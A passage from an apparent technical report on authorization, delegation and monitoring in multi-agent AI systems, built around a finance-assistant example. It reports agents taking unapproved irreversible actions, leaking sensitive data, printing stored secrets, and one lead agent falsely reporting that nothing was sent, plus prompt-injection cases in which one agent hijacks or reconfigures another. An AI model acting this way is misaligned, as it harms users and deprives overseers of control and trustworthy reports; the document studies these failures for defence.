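A company building the finance assistant will probably start from an existing framework or product instead of writing its own monitor. It then has to add any controls the framework or product lacks.

### Eight requirements and four systems

Dantuluri and Sundi, who built the token broker described earlier, also examined what four common systems provide by default. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are frameworks, or libraries for building agents and groups of agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools and includes authorization rules. The results date from 31 August 2026 and apply to the versions they examined.

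The researchers rated each system against eight requirements. The table explains them for the finance assistant and gives the ratings for MCP.

| Requirement | For the finance assistant | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable authority | Every sub-agent's grant leads back to the user | In part |
| Attenuation | The invoice reader's grant is no wider than the lead agent's | No |
| Tokens tied to a holder | A thief cannot use a stolen token | In part |
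| Short lifetimes | Tokens expire soon after the job | Yes |
| Key rotation | Keys and passwords change automatically | In part |
| Revocation | A cancelled run quickly loses its authority everywhere | In part |
| Complete audit log | An auditor can trace each payment to its grants | No |
| Enforcement outside the model | A monitor decides whether a call runs | In part |

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight, even in part.

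The evidence is strongest for LangGraph, the only system that Dantuluri and Sundi ran. They built a working LangGraph program with a script in place of the model, and the framework carried out calls that were outside the agent's task. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they read the code that runs tools. For MCP, they read the July 2026 edition of the authorization rules, but that isn't evidence of whether the people who run MCP servers follow them. Many apparently don't, according to a study Dantuluri and Sundi cite, which found that more than 40% of 7,973 live servers offered tools without any authentication. The study also tested 119 servers for flaws in their use of OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

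Several of the MCP ratings are uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. A second table, which compares standards, gives MCP no credit for key rotation or revocation but partial credit for its audit log. According to the text, MCP also does not record delegation between agents, yet both tables give it partial credit for traceability. The paper consistently reports that MCP does not provide attenuation.

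A score of zero also sounds worse than it is, because none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system and developers can add one. Dantuluri and Sundi have a commercial reason to emphasize the gap, since their paper describes VotalAI's own product as meeting the requirements.

The eight requirements omit two controls that the finance assistant needs: a limit on the agents' combined spending and a way for a company to reserve an action for the lead agent. A framework could meet all eight and still let the lead agent pass its payment authority to the batch drafter. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, likewise identifies limits on the combined effect of permitted calls as one of the main unsolved problems.

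### A separate audit of LangGraph

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, independently reached the same conclusion about LangGraph. The audit also covered LangChain (a related framework), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. It did not cover CrewAI, AutoGen, MCP or delegation between agents.

Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes choosing which tools an agent can use from deciding whether it may make a particular call with particular values. By default, all the audited systems controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked whether it was allowed to make a particular call. Stripe's toolkit, for example, lets a company limit an agent to certain actions, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Checking the call's format would catch an amount that isn't a number,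 but not a correctly formatted payment to a thief.

In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, a scripted agent requested that the merchant's payout account be replaced with an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change. ScopeGate, a control by Mellafe Zuvic, blocked it because the new account was not on an operator-approved list. ScopeGate also checks that the tool is on the operator's list, that the amount is below a ceiling, and that the call carries a key that prevents accidental repeats. It blocks any call that fails a check or causes an error.

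ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. The tests had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount because checking whether that value is greater than the ceiling returns "false". Like Dantuluri and Sundi, Mellafe Zuvic proposes a remedy for the gap that the audit reports, but the code for ScopeGate is public, so others can repeat the tests.

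The missing check matters more when sub-agents use cheap models. Mellafe Zuvic also summarizes a test of 27 models that read planted instructions presented as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of cases, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. Results varied widely within both groups, and the comparison is reported without a margin of error. Developers often recommend cheaper models for simple delegated work. In the finance assistant, this work would probably include reading invoices, the task most exposed to text from outsiders.

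### What sub-agents inherit in coding agents

Many coding agents now support sub-agents, and in March 2026 Willison listed documentation for seven. The table compares the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. The Claude Code entries come from Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* as it stood in autumn 2026. The Codex entries come from OpenAI's September 2026 documentation, except the depth limit, which comes from a June edition of OpenAI's *Subagents*. The OpenCode entries describe the agent as of September and come from *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents.

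| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a sub-agent inherits | The main agent's permission mode and most of its tools | The parent's sandbox and approval settings | Only the parent's prohibitions |
| Limits for each sub-agent | Lists of allowed and denied tools | Its own sandbox setting, such as read-only | Its own permission rules |
| Whether it can create others | Yes, up to three layers below the main agent | Not by default in June; the September settings list no depth limit | Only if the user enables it, and then without a depth limit |

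*Ring-0 by Default* (October 2026) supports the entries on inheritance for Claude Code and Codex. It tested these two and Google's Gemini CLI in nine combinations of program and permission mode, with five runs of each. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write files outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. This inheritance satisfies attenuation but not least privilege. The test covered only one kind of permission, and users can set narrower limits for a sub-agent.

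Some of those limits stop working when the main agent has broad access. If the user has told Claude Code to skip permission prompts, every sub-agent skips them too, even if its settings specify a stricter permission mode. Codex passes on the sandbox and approval choices that the user made during the session, even if the sub-agent's file sets different defaults. If the user gives Codex full access, as in Shumer's case, that file may not keep a sub-agent confined.

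A sub-agent in Claude Code can also have more authority than the agent that started it. The user can define a sub-agent that edits files without asking, even if the main agent has to ask, or connect one to an MCP server that the main agent cannot reach. The extra authority comes from the person who wrote the definition, so each definition works like another root grant. A company can use this to keep a sensitive tool away from the main agent, but anyone reviewing the system then has to read every definition, because the main agent's limits don't bound what its sub-agents can do.

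### Mistakes in a sub-agent's definition

In Claude Code, the finance department could define the invoice reader in a short text file and give it only tools for reading and searching files. Two easy mistakes would weaken that limit.

The first is to include the shell, which runs operating-system commands. A sub-agent that has a shell but no editing tools can still try to change files through commands, and only the permission rules or the sandbox can stop it. A shell can also expose passwords. *Ring-0 by Default* found that in all three products a program could read the environment variables of the same user's other programs, where developers often store passwords and access keys. When asked for such a secret, Codex printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code in four of five, while Gemini CLI hid it every time. A shorter list of tools therefore doesn't protect the bank password from a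 sub-agent with a shell if the password is in an environment variable.

The other mistake is misspelling the name of a setting. Claude Code ignores settings it doesn't recognize and reports no error. If the misspelled setting is the one that lists a sub-agent's tools, the sub-agent inherits every tool that sub-agents can have, instead of only those listed. Recent versions report unrecognized settings, but only in a debug log.

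The company also has to stop agents from editing these files. Claude Code detects a changed definition within seconds and uses it for the next hand-off. In September 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that one coding agent could reconfigure another (Kolhe, 2026, *Control the Chain, Secure the System*). An attacker who hijacks Copilot through a prompt injection can use it to change Claude's configuration in a shared project, and Claude then runs the attacker's code. Administrators can reduce this risk by deploying definitions centrally, because these override a project's own definitions with the same names.

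### Limits on the number of sub-agents

Claude Code lets up to 20 sub-agents run at once by default but does not limit how many an agent can create during a session. Its limit of three layers does not cap the total either, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Codex defaults to one layer and six open threads, according to its June documentation. OpenAI advises users to keep that depth unless they need more, because a broad instruction can make agents delegate repeatedly when the limit is deeper.

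The finance assistant needs only one layer of sub-agents. In Claude Code, the company can set the depth to one, which stops sub-agents from creating others. It can also list the types of sub-agent that the lead agent may start. Claude Code applies this list only to an agent that runs the main session and ignores it in the definition of a sub-agent that can create others.

### How approvals reach the user

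When a background sub-agent in Claude Code needs permission, the request appears in the main session with the sub-agent's name. The user can refuse that one action without stopping the sub-agent. If the user gives permission for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies it to every agent in the session, including the main agent. Suppose an order-matching sub-agent asks to open the contracts folder and the user allows this for the session. The main agent can then open the folder without asking. For a reserved act, the user should therefore approve one call at a time.

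Codex labels each request with the thread it came from, and the user can open that thread before deciding. If Codex can't show the user a request, as in an unattended run, the action fails and the parent receives the error. Bucci recommends this refusal by default. ChatGPT Work, which runs sub-agents on OpenAI's servers, does not offer Codex's local sandbox and approval settings. Its sub-agents use the tools available to the parent chat, and permissions for websites and connected services depend on the tool.

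A sub-agent's report can also contain a false approval. Kolhe describes a demonstration by Unit 42, a security research group, in which a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The research agent hid an instruction in its answer, and the assistant bought ten shares, though the user saw only the news.

Claude Code adds a header to each report that a sub-agent returns as its result, with a notice that any approval in the report carries no authority from the user. The software also scans for text that imitates system messages and flags it, but does not remove anything or determine whether the text is malicious. The main agent could still treat a false report as true. Anthropic therefore warns that the scan is no substitute for restricting what a sub-agent can access. Tool calls still have to pass the usual permission checks.

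A user who tries to stop a task also needs to know whether it has stopped. In the *Ring-0 by Default* tests, Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. A company should therefore confirm that the process has ended rather than rely on the task list. In the same tests, Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping background processes.

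### What token exchange records

Products from different companies need a common way to show who is acting for whom. OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), the format for token requests mentioned earlier, provides one. Along with the token for the person whose authority it wants to use, an agent can send the issuer a token that identifies the agent that will act. After two hand-offs, the invoice reader's token could contain this information:

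| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Finance employee | Whose authority the agent uses |
| Actor | Invoice reader | Who is acting now |
| Actor inside that actor | Lead agent | Who acted before |

The standard calls this delegation. It also allows impersonation, in which the token identifies only the employee, so the document service cannot detect that an agent is acting for her.

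RFC 8693 requires a service to base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. The record of earlier actors is informational. If the company discovers that an attacker controls the lead agent, a service that follows the standard will not refuse the invoice reader's token just because it names the lead agent as an earlier actor. The company has to revoke the tokens that came from the lead agent or add a rule of its own.

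Token exchange does not guarantee attenuation either. An agent can request a particular scope, but the standard lets the issuer decide what to grant and does not require the new scope to fit within the old one. A company can make its issuer check this, as the broker does. This is why Dantuluri and Sundi give token exchange only partial credit for attenuation. In their reading, it provides traceability and short lifetimes but does not tie a token to its holder, cover revocation or require enforcement outside the model.

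Kolhe argues that with OAuth, no cryptographic link to the original user remains by the third hand-off. That can be true of ordinary OAuth tokens, but an issuer that uses token exchange can sign a token that names the user and every earlier actor. The agents sign nothing, so anyone relying on that token must still trust the issuer.

Kolhe would prefer tokens that agents can narrow offline, such as macaroons or Biscuits, but notes that no major identity provider supported either directly in March 2026. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, an identity provider.

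### Drafts that try to fill the gap

The draft by Niyikiza discussed earlier would add exact rules, which token exchange lacks, for deciding whether a child's limits fit within its parent's. However, anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and submission does not imply endorsement. Such drafts expire after six months unless renewed. Even OAuth 2.1, the planned revision of the main standard, was still a draft in 2026.

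Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine existing standards and found that none met all eight requirements. When one agent hands work to another, a company would want a new token that is narrower, tied to the sub-agent, short-lived and checked outside the model. Separate standards and token designs cover parts of this, but Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard way to combine them, so each company has to decide for itself. Agents from companies that make different choices may be unable to accept each other's tokens.

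The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for signing in to websites, has also published a paper on agent identity. Kolhe quotes it as describing repeated delegation between specialized agents as the source of an agent ecosystem's power. The paper also warns that this delegation multiplies difficulties such as narrowing authority along a chain, keeping someone accountable, and connecting identity systems that were not designed to work together.

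### What companies have to do

A company can ignore all these technical standards unless a law, a contract or its own promises require it to follow them. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard to which MacFarland mapped the controls, is also voluntary. Its requirements bind only organizations that choose to be certified or have otherwise agreed to follow it. It requires senior management to assign responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles, but lets management decide what authority each role has. The finance department could meet this requirement by naming the employee who approves payments.

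Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI and the 2026 work on agent identity and authorization by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are both voluntary guidance.

In March 2026, Kolhe cited the European Union AI Act's rules on traceability and human oversight for high-risk systems as a reason to control delegation. An amendment has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

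Article 14 of the AI Act limits what people may leave to software. When a high-risk system identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face, an organization may not act on the match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although the Act allows exceptions for some policing and border work. An assistant that checks suppliers' invoices does not identify people this way and is probably not high-risk, so if the company wants two people to approve large payments, it has to write that rule itself.

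## Whether the user's limits survive the hand-offs

When no software enforces a limit, it holds only if every agent that could break it knows and respects it. The finance assistant's user asks in ordinary language for the payments to be prepared, but says to send no money until she has approved the batch. The lead agent then writes its own instructions for the batch drafter, perhaps "Turn the matched invoices into a payment batch so that it can go out today." Nobody attacked the system, but the lead agent left out the limit when it shortened the request, so the drafter doesn't have it.

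### Constraint drift

In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this problem constraint drift, which they define as the loss of a safety limit's "operational force" while agents summarize, delegate and use tools. A limit has this force if it is available when the agent acts, attached to the authority behind the action, and checkable against the action's effects, and if an investigator can later reconstruct why the action went ahead. A limit can lose this force even if it still appears in the first prompt and the final report.

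Li and colleagues distinguish five overlapping kinds of drift, shown here with examples from the finance assistant.

| Kind | Finance example |
|---|---|
| Memory | A summary of a long session leaves out the ban on paying |
| Authority | Permission to read supplier records turns into permission to edit them |
| Information flow | Bank details appear in a message to an agent that should not see them |
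| Accountability | The log records a payment but not the approval behind it |
| Utility-induced | An agent skips a check so that it can report every invoice as matched |

They propose keeping each important limit as a signed record outside the conversation, with a version and an expiry time, and checking it before every critical action. They tried part of this on 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. A filter on the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 27.2% of runs to 2.9%, but private data still leaked through messages between agents in 68.8% of runs. When software also checked those messages and the shared memory, the share of runs with any leak fell from 68.9% to 5.7%. The test covered only leaks, so it provides no evidence about delegated authority.

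Li and colleagues argue that only limits that decide whether a critical action may go ahead need a form that a program can check. The ban on paying before approval is easy to check this way. People can handle the rest, including instructions such as "be careful with this data", which a program cannot check. Tallam (2026) makes a related argument in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that authorization has to hold at every point in a network of delegations, so checking it only where the request enters is not enough.

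### How a requirement becomes a remark

A hand-off can mention a limit and still weaken it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using invented office tasks in which a required approval was missing. One model call read the full record and correctly identified the problem. A second wrote a hand-off, and a third read the hand-off but not the original policy, then chose an action.

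When the hand-off stated the requirement directly, the third call never chose a forbidden action. In another version, the hand-off left the next agent to resolve the missing approval. Of these hand-offs, 76.7% no longer presented the requirement as binding, and the third call chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. A typical weakened hand-off described the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline.

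The researchers then repaired 64 weakened hand-offs by adding four facts: that the work must stop, what is missing, who can provide it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Leaving out the fact that the work must stop raised them to 7.0%, while leaving out any one of the others made no difference. Telling the acting agent to check for authorization also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%, but left the hand-off misleading for any other agent that read it.

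These rates do not show how often ordinary systems lose the user's limits, because Sun and colleagues deliberately produced weak hand-offs and instructed the acting agent to treat mere caveats as non-binding. The experiment does suggest what the lead agent should write to the batch drafter: "Stop after drafting and return the draft to me. The user has not approved payment, and only she can approve it."

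A single agent can also lose limits when it summarizes its own work to save space. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that the first such summary dropped about a third of the rules against cheating on average in one set of long programming tasks, and that the losses grew with each further summary. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studies the related case of an agent whose stored record of its permissions no longer matches what the user authorized.

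### The MasDrift experiment

MasDrift, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues that includes the vendor-payment task described earlier, tests whether the user's limits hold when nobody tries to weaken them. It has 600 office tasks in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales, customer support, healthcare and law. On average, a task has about four required steps and three reserved actions, which the agents may not take without the user's approval. The agents have working tools for both, along with some irrelevant tools, so the list of tools doesn't reveal which actions are reserved. Of the reserved actions, 99% are irreversible.

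The researchers gave the same tasks to nine arrangements of agents:

- **A single agent** received the whole request and all the tools.
- **Peer networks** had two, four or eight equal agents. Any agent could pass work to any other, with at most six hand-offs in total.
- **Hierarchies** had one, two or three levels of supervisors above the workers. Each supervisor directed two agents and had to hear from both before finishing.
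- **Specialized teams** repeated the four-agent network and the two-level hierarchy with a different role for each agent.

A task counted as complete only if the agents finished every required step, and as containing an unauthorized action if at least one reserved action took effect. Ordinary code checked both from the record of tool calls. A language model judged whether the limit reached the acting agents intact and whether sensitive information reached the wrong audience. On a sample labelled by people, its judgments about lost limits were correct 91% of the time.

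Five of the six configurations used one model throughout: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol. The sixth put Sol in charge of Nano agents. Xu and colleagues report 90,000 runs, one for each combination of task, arrangement, configuration and control. However, the all-Sol teams may have run 200 tasks per arrangement rather than 600. Their rates of completion, unauthorized actions, disclosure and lost limits in each arrangement are all multiples of half a percentage point, and their count of lost limits also fits 200 tasks. In that case, a rate of 1.5% for Sol would represent three tasks.

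### Hierarchies finish more work and overstep more often

The table gives averages over the five configurations that used a single model, without any added controls.

| Arrangement | Agents | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peer network | 2 | 87.0% | 0.8% |
| Peer network | 4 | 86.3% | 0.8% |
| Peer network | 8 | 85.7% | 0.6% |
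| Specialized peer network | 4 | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| One-level hierarchy | 3 | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 7 | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three-level hierarchy | 15 | 98.6% | 19.8% |
| Specialized two-level hierarchy | 7 | 97.9% | 12.6% |

Overall, hierarchies took unauthorized actions in 11.7% of tasks and peer networks in 0.7%. Hierarchies also completed more tasks, 97.1% compared with 86.1%. The third level of supervisors did more harm than good, since it raised completion by half a percentage point and unauthorized actions by eight percentage points. Specialized roles didn't help either, even though one worker in the specialized hierarchy was assigned to check the work against the user's constraints.

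Deeper hierarchies also had more agents, more hand-offs and more tool calls, so Xu and colleagues do not attribute the increase to depth alone. DeepSeek made about 90 tool calls per task in a three-level hierarchy and seven when it worked alone. More calls mean more chances to overstep, but this explains only part of the increase, because the share of DeepSeek's calls that were reserved actions was also higher, at about 1.2% in the hierarchy and 0.1% alone.

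Xu and colleagues argue that the number of agents cannot explain the gap, because the peer network and the three-level hierarchy each had eight agents carrying out tasks. But the hierarchy had to use all eight, while six hand-offs could involve at most seven of the peers. The peers also made far fewer tool calls.

The rate also varied by model. In three-level hierarchies, it was 33.5% for Qwen, 26.2% for DeepSeek, 23.0% for Gemini, 15.3% for Nano and only 1.0% for Sol. Coordination made the first four models much less reliable, but Sol had the same rate when it worked alone.

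Information also reached the wrong people more often in hierarchies, in 8.4% of tasks on average, compared with 3.1% in peer networks, where DeepSeek accounted for nearly all the cases. In one task, agents were supposed to draft an audit of customer-support tickets for the user to review. Instead, they emailed an outside compliance office, and two of the messages described which tickets contained a social security number, a full card number or health information. About a fifth of the judge's positive findings on disclosure were wrong in the human-labelled sample, so these rates are less certain than those for unauthorized actions.

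The low rate for a single agent depends on the user stating her limits outright. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models working alone on 648 tasks. Each task offered a tempting shortcut, and the limits often came from professional norms. The models that completed over 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43–61% of runs, most often by collecting data they did not need. These rates show that an agent can overstep without any hand-off, but they do not describe everyday use, because the study kept only tasks in which at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut.

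### Lost limits and ignored limits

Xu and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' results to the task being restated between the user and the workers, but their measurements support this explanation better for some models than for others. In Gemini's three-level hierarchies, unauthorized actions occurred in 23.0% of tasks, but the judge found a weakened or missing limit in only 1.0%. In at least 22% of tasks, an agent took a reserved action even though the judge found the limit intact. The judge misses some losses, but it detected 83% of those in the human-labelled sample, so its errors are unlikely to explain the gap.

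The agents' standing instructions may partly explain this result. Workers in the hierarchies were told to complete the delegated work "end-to-end" and use every relevant tool. The single agent was told it was responsible for staying within what the user had asked for. Peers received neither instruction. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a hierarchy from the effect of telling its workers to complete the work end-to-end.

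When a limit was lost, it was usually lost at the first hand-off, which accounted for 88% of losses in one-level hierarchies, 84% in two-level hierarchies and 72% in three-level ones. About three quarters of all recorded losses came from teams led by Sol, so these figures mainly reflect how Sol restates a task. For DeepSeek, the first hand-off accounted for only 53% of losses. The breakdown also appears to contain an error, since it lists 733 losses for Qwen, while Qwen's published loss rates imply about 55.

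### A strong lead agent with cheaper workers

Companies can save money by having an expensive model plan the work and cheaper ones carry it out. The next table compares this arrangement with teams that used one model throughout, with results averaged over the four hierarchies.

| Team | Limit weakened or lost | Unauthorized action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% | 99.1% |
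| Sol leading Nano agents | 50.9% | 24.9% | 98.1% |
| All Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% | 97.6% |

Sol often failed to pass on the limit, but Sol workers rarely took reserved actions. Nano workers took them more often. The mixed team therefore did worse than either model on its own, and a company that tested only Sol would have missed the problem.

In one healthcare task, the user wanted a consultation note ready for a doctor's signature before it went back to the referring physician. Sol gave the first team about 1,700 characters of instructions, which included marking the note for signature but omitted that nobody could send it yet. The next supervisor, a Nano agent, passed on an empty message. A worker then sent the note to the referring physician, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside records system.

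Other agents also dropped the limit. In another task, a school had requested a child's immunization record, and a nurse had to review it before anyone sent it. Sol told both of its team supervisors not to send anything. One supervisor again passed on empty messages, and two workers each sent the record to the school. The other team received the limit, stopped at the draft and asked the user. Sol then incorrectly reported that nothing had been sent.

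The empty messages were partly due to the test software, which passed on only what the sender had written just before calling the transfer tool. If a supervisor wrote nothing at that point, the hand-off was empty. A company could prevent this by rejecting empty hand-offs, but it would still have to catch long, careful ones that leave out the user's limit, as Sol's did in the first case.

### Two ways to enforce the original limits

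Xu and colleagues then tested two controls that do not depend on agents repeating the limit. In both, a separate model first reads the user's request and the tools' names and descriptions. It then writes one rule for each tool, stating what the tool may be used for and assigning it one of three authorization stages.

| Stage | Level | Meaning | Finance example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current request | 0 | The original request is sufficient | Draft a payment batch |
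| After approval | 1 | The user must first approve the action | Submit the batch |
| Never | 2 | Nobody can authorize the action within this request | Search personnel files |

When an agent proposes a call, a monitor also gives its scope a level: 0 if the call is within the permitted scope, 1 if this is uncertain and 2 if it is outside. The higher of the two levels decides what happens:

verdict = max(scope level, stage level)

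The monitor allows the call at level 0, asks the user at level 1, and refuses at level 2. If the lead agent tries to submit this week's batch, the scope level is 0 and the stage level is 1, so the monitor asks the user. If it tries to submit last month's batch, the scope level is 2, so the monitor refuses.

The two controls differ in which copy of the rules the monitor uses.

The monitor keeps the original rules outside the team and checks every call against them. Even if the lead agent doesn't pass on the ban on paying, the monitor's rule for the payment tool stays the same.

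At each hand-off, a model writes a new copy of the rules for the receiving agent. The model works from the sender's copy, the subtask, the receiver's role and the list of tools, but not the user's original request. It can narrow a scope or choose a stricter stage, but ordinary code prevents it from removing or loosening any existing restriction. When branches of the work merge, the strictest version of each rule applies. The monitor checks each call against the acting agent's copy.

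The results below are averages over the eight arrangements with more than one agent.

| Configuration | Unauthorized: no control | Source | Carried | Completed: no control | Source | Carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.0% | 94.7% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 90.1% | 91.2% | 85.1% |
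| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 94.7% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Sol leading Nano agents | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 89.7% | 57.9% |

Xu and colleagues write that carrying the policy eliminated unauthorized actions, although their full results show 0.2% for Gemini. Carrying the policy also lowered the mixed team's completion by 36.3 points and blocked up to 54.5% of the required calls that agents attempted. Checking against the source blocked at most 3.5% of those calls and lowered completion by 1.6 points on average. It also added fewer tokens, 7–19% compared with 16–42% for the carried policy.

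### When the user refuses

The table understates how well the source check prevents unauthorized actions. The experiment had no live user, so the software automatically approved every confirmation request from the monitor. If the lead agent tried to pay, the monitor would correctly stop and ask, the software would approve, and the payment would count against the source check.

Xu and colleagues therefore replayed the same runs with every confirmation request refused. Under the source check, unauthorized actions fell to between 0% and 0.1% in all six configurations. So almost all the remaining failures in the table were actions that the monitor had caught but the automatic user had approved. Completion fell by no more than 1.1 points in five configurations. For Sol it fell by 5.8 points, to 87.8%, because more of its confirmation requests concerned required work.

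In the replay, the agents could not change their plans after a refusal, so a live session might complete more. A careful user would approve the necessary calls and refuse the others, which should bring her close to the better figure on both measures. She would not need to pay constant attention, since the monitor asked for confirmation on only 1–3% of calls.

Neither experiment isolates the monitor's effect, because both controls also added the policy to the agents' instructions. With the source check, the share of all-Sol runs that lost the limit fell from 44.7% to 1.1%. The added text probably helped, because a monitor that only allows or refuses calls cannot restore a sentence missing from a hand-off. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the source check may have both repaired the hand-offs and blocked bad actions. A company that copies only the monitor may see its agents propose more forbidden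 actions, although the monitor should still stop them.

### What the comparison means for attenuation

MasDrift's carried policy follows the rule of attenuation, under which a hand-off can narrow authority but not restore it, and the code enforced this rule correctly. Completion fell because the model that narrowed the policy had no access to the user's request or the work still to come, and it removed authority that agents later needed.

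Attenuation does not require a model to decide how far to narrow a grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues let a child grant keep everything its parent allows except the full delegation depth, and in *Bounded Agents* the infrastructure calculates each sub-agent's scope. Xu and colleagues tested neither method. Their result is evidence against leaving the decision to a poorly informed model, but it doesn't show that grants narrowed by fixed rules would block as much work.

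Fixed rules are difficult too, because the authority an agent needs can change during a task. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that drafts before it sends. A grant fixed at the start is either too small to finish the job or larger than most of the job requires. The paper also warns against giving an agent whatever authority it currently needs, since an attacker who controls the agent can change what it appears to need. The weekly invoice run is predictable enough for the company to set each role's scope in advance, but that may not be possible for a less familiar request.

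The experiment also leaves out the main reason to narrow a sub-agent's authority, which is to limit the damage if an attacker takes it over. Every agent in MasDrift was trying to do its job, and the source check applied the same rules to all of them. In the finance assistant, those rules would let the invoice reader draft payments, because the user's request authorizes the team to draft them. That permission does little harm unless an attacker plants an instruction in an invoice telling the invoice reader to draft a payment.

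Both controls also depend on the first set of rules being correct. If the model that writes them wrongly marks payment as part of the current request, neither the source check nor the carried policy will stop a payment, just as DelegateGuard could not correct a faulty root grant. Such errors were rare in MasDrift, where the source check allowed 95–99% of calls to required tools and intercepted at least 98% of attempted reserved actions. But the tasks were synthetic and in English, and their limits were stated explicitly. They included no coding work, so the results can't be used to estimate how much delegation contributed to the Codex deletion.

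A company can use both approaches. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing authority at each delegation and also checking every privileged action against current authority, without accepting another agent's output as proof. For the finance assistant, the company could set the invoice reader's scope in advance so that it can never draft a payment. When the lead agent submits the batch, the monitor would check for the user's own approval, regardless of what the agents reported about it during the hand-offs.

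## What the limits cost in task performance, and how tight to set them

A monitor that stops a false payment can also stop a correct one. To decide how tight its limits should be, a company has to count both the false and the correct payments they stop.

| Cost | Finance example |
|---|---|
| Required work blocked | The order matcher cannot open a contract it needs, so an invoice stays unmatched |
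| Time and tokens | An agent tries two refused calls before it finds a permitted one |
| Human attention | The user answers forty approval requests |
| Labour of writing policies | Someone in finance decides which tools agents may not combine |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users, as well as the attacks a control prevents. Researchers have not agreed on criteria for these measurements, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

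### Required work that the checks block

*Bounded Agents* provides some of the most detailed figures on lost work. Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairs from the AgentDojo benchmark, each combining a user's task with an attack. One version of the checks refused every action that needed a person's approval. The other simulated a person who approved any action that met all the other requirements. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model completed the user's task, averaged over three runs.

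| Task suite | Pairs | No checks | Approvals refused | Approvals simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 560 | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 144 | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 140 | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Messaging | 105 | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| Change over all pairs | 949 | | −13.9 points | −8.6 points |

Simulated approval recovered 5.3 of the 13.9 points lost. The remaining 8.6 points were lost to the other checks, which blocked required work even when a person would have approved it.

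The banking suite is the closest to the finance assistant, and its score fell the most when the software refused approvals. The 18.8-point drop is more than a quarter of the tasks the model completed without the checks. In the travel suite, the checks did not measurably lower the score once approvals were available, since the 0.2-point gain is smaller than the variation between runs. The messaging suite's results varied by about five points from run to run, so the difference between its two versions may be due to chance.

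A company's first attempt would probably block more than this, because Muruaga tested the configuration for each suite and corrected programming errors and unworkable policies before the final runs. The benchmark is synthetic and every pair contained an attack, so the figures do not measure how much the limits reduce task performance on an ordinary day.

Progent, the rule-based control that Muruaga also tested, reduced task completion about as much as *Bounded Agents* did. Muruaga ran both systems with the same model, using hand-written policies for Progent. Progent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, while *Bounded Agents* with simulated approvals completed 58.8% and 86.7%. The weighted difference of 1.6 points in Progent's favour was within the two-point margin that Muruaga had set in advance for equivalence. The comparison used an older version of Progent, and Muruaga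 has not released the data from the Progent runs. The difference in task completion gives a company little reason to prefer either system.

Losses vary much more across other designs. DelegateGuard's agents completed all 45 benign tasks in one study, while one team in MasDrift lost 36 points when its agents carried a policy through hand-offs.

Agents can also complete just as much work under a tighter limit. *SkillScope* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Its controls reduced task chains with excess privileges from 249 to 27, and the agents still completed all 249 tasks in the test of legitimate work. The controls remove these privileges from the skill's default behaviour and make them available when the current task authorizes and requires them. Deleting the same privileges outright substantially reduced completion.

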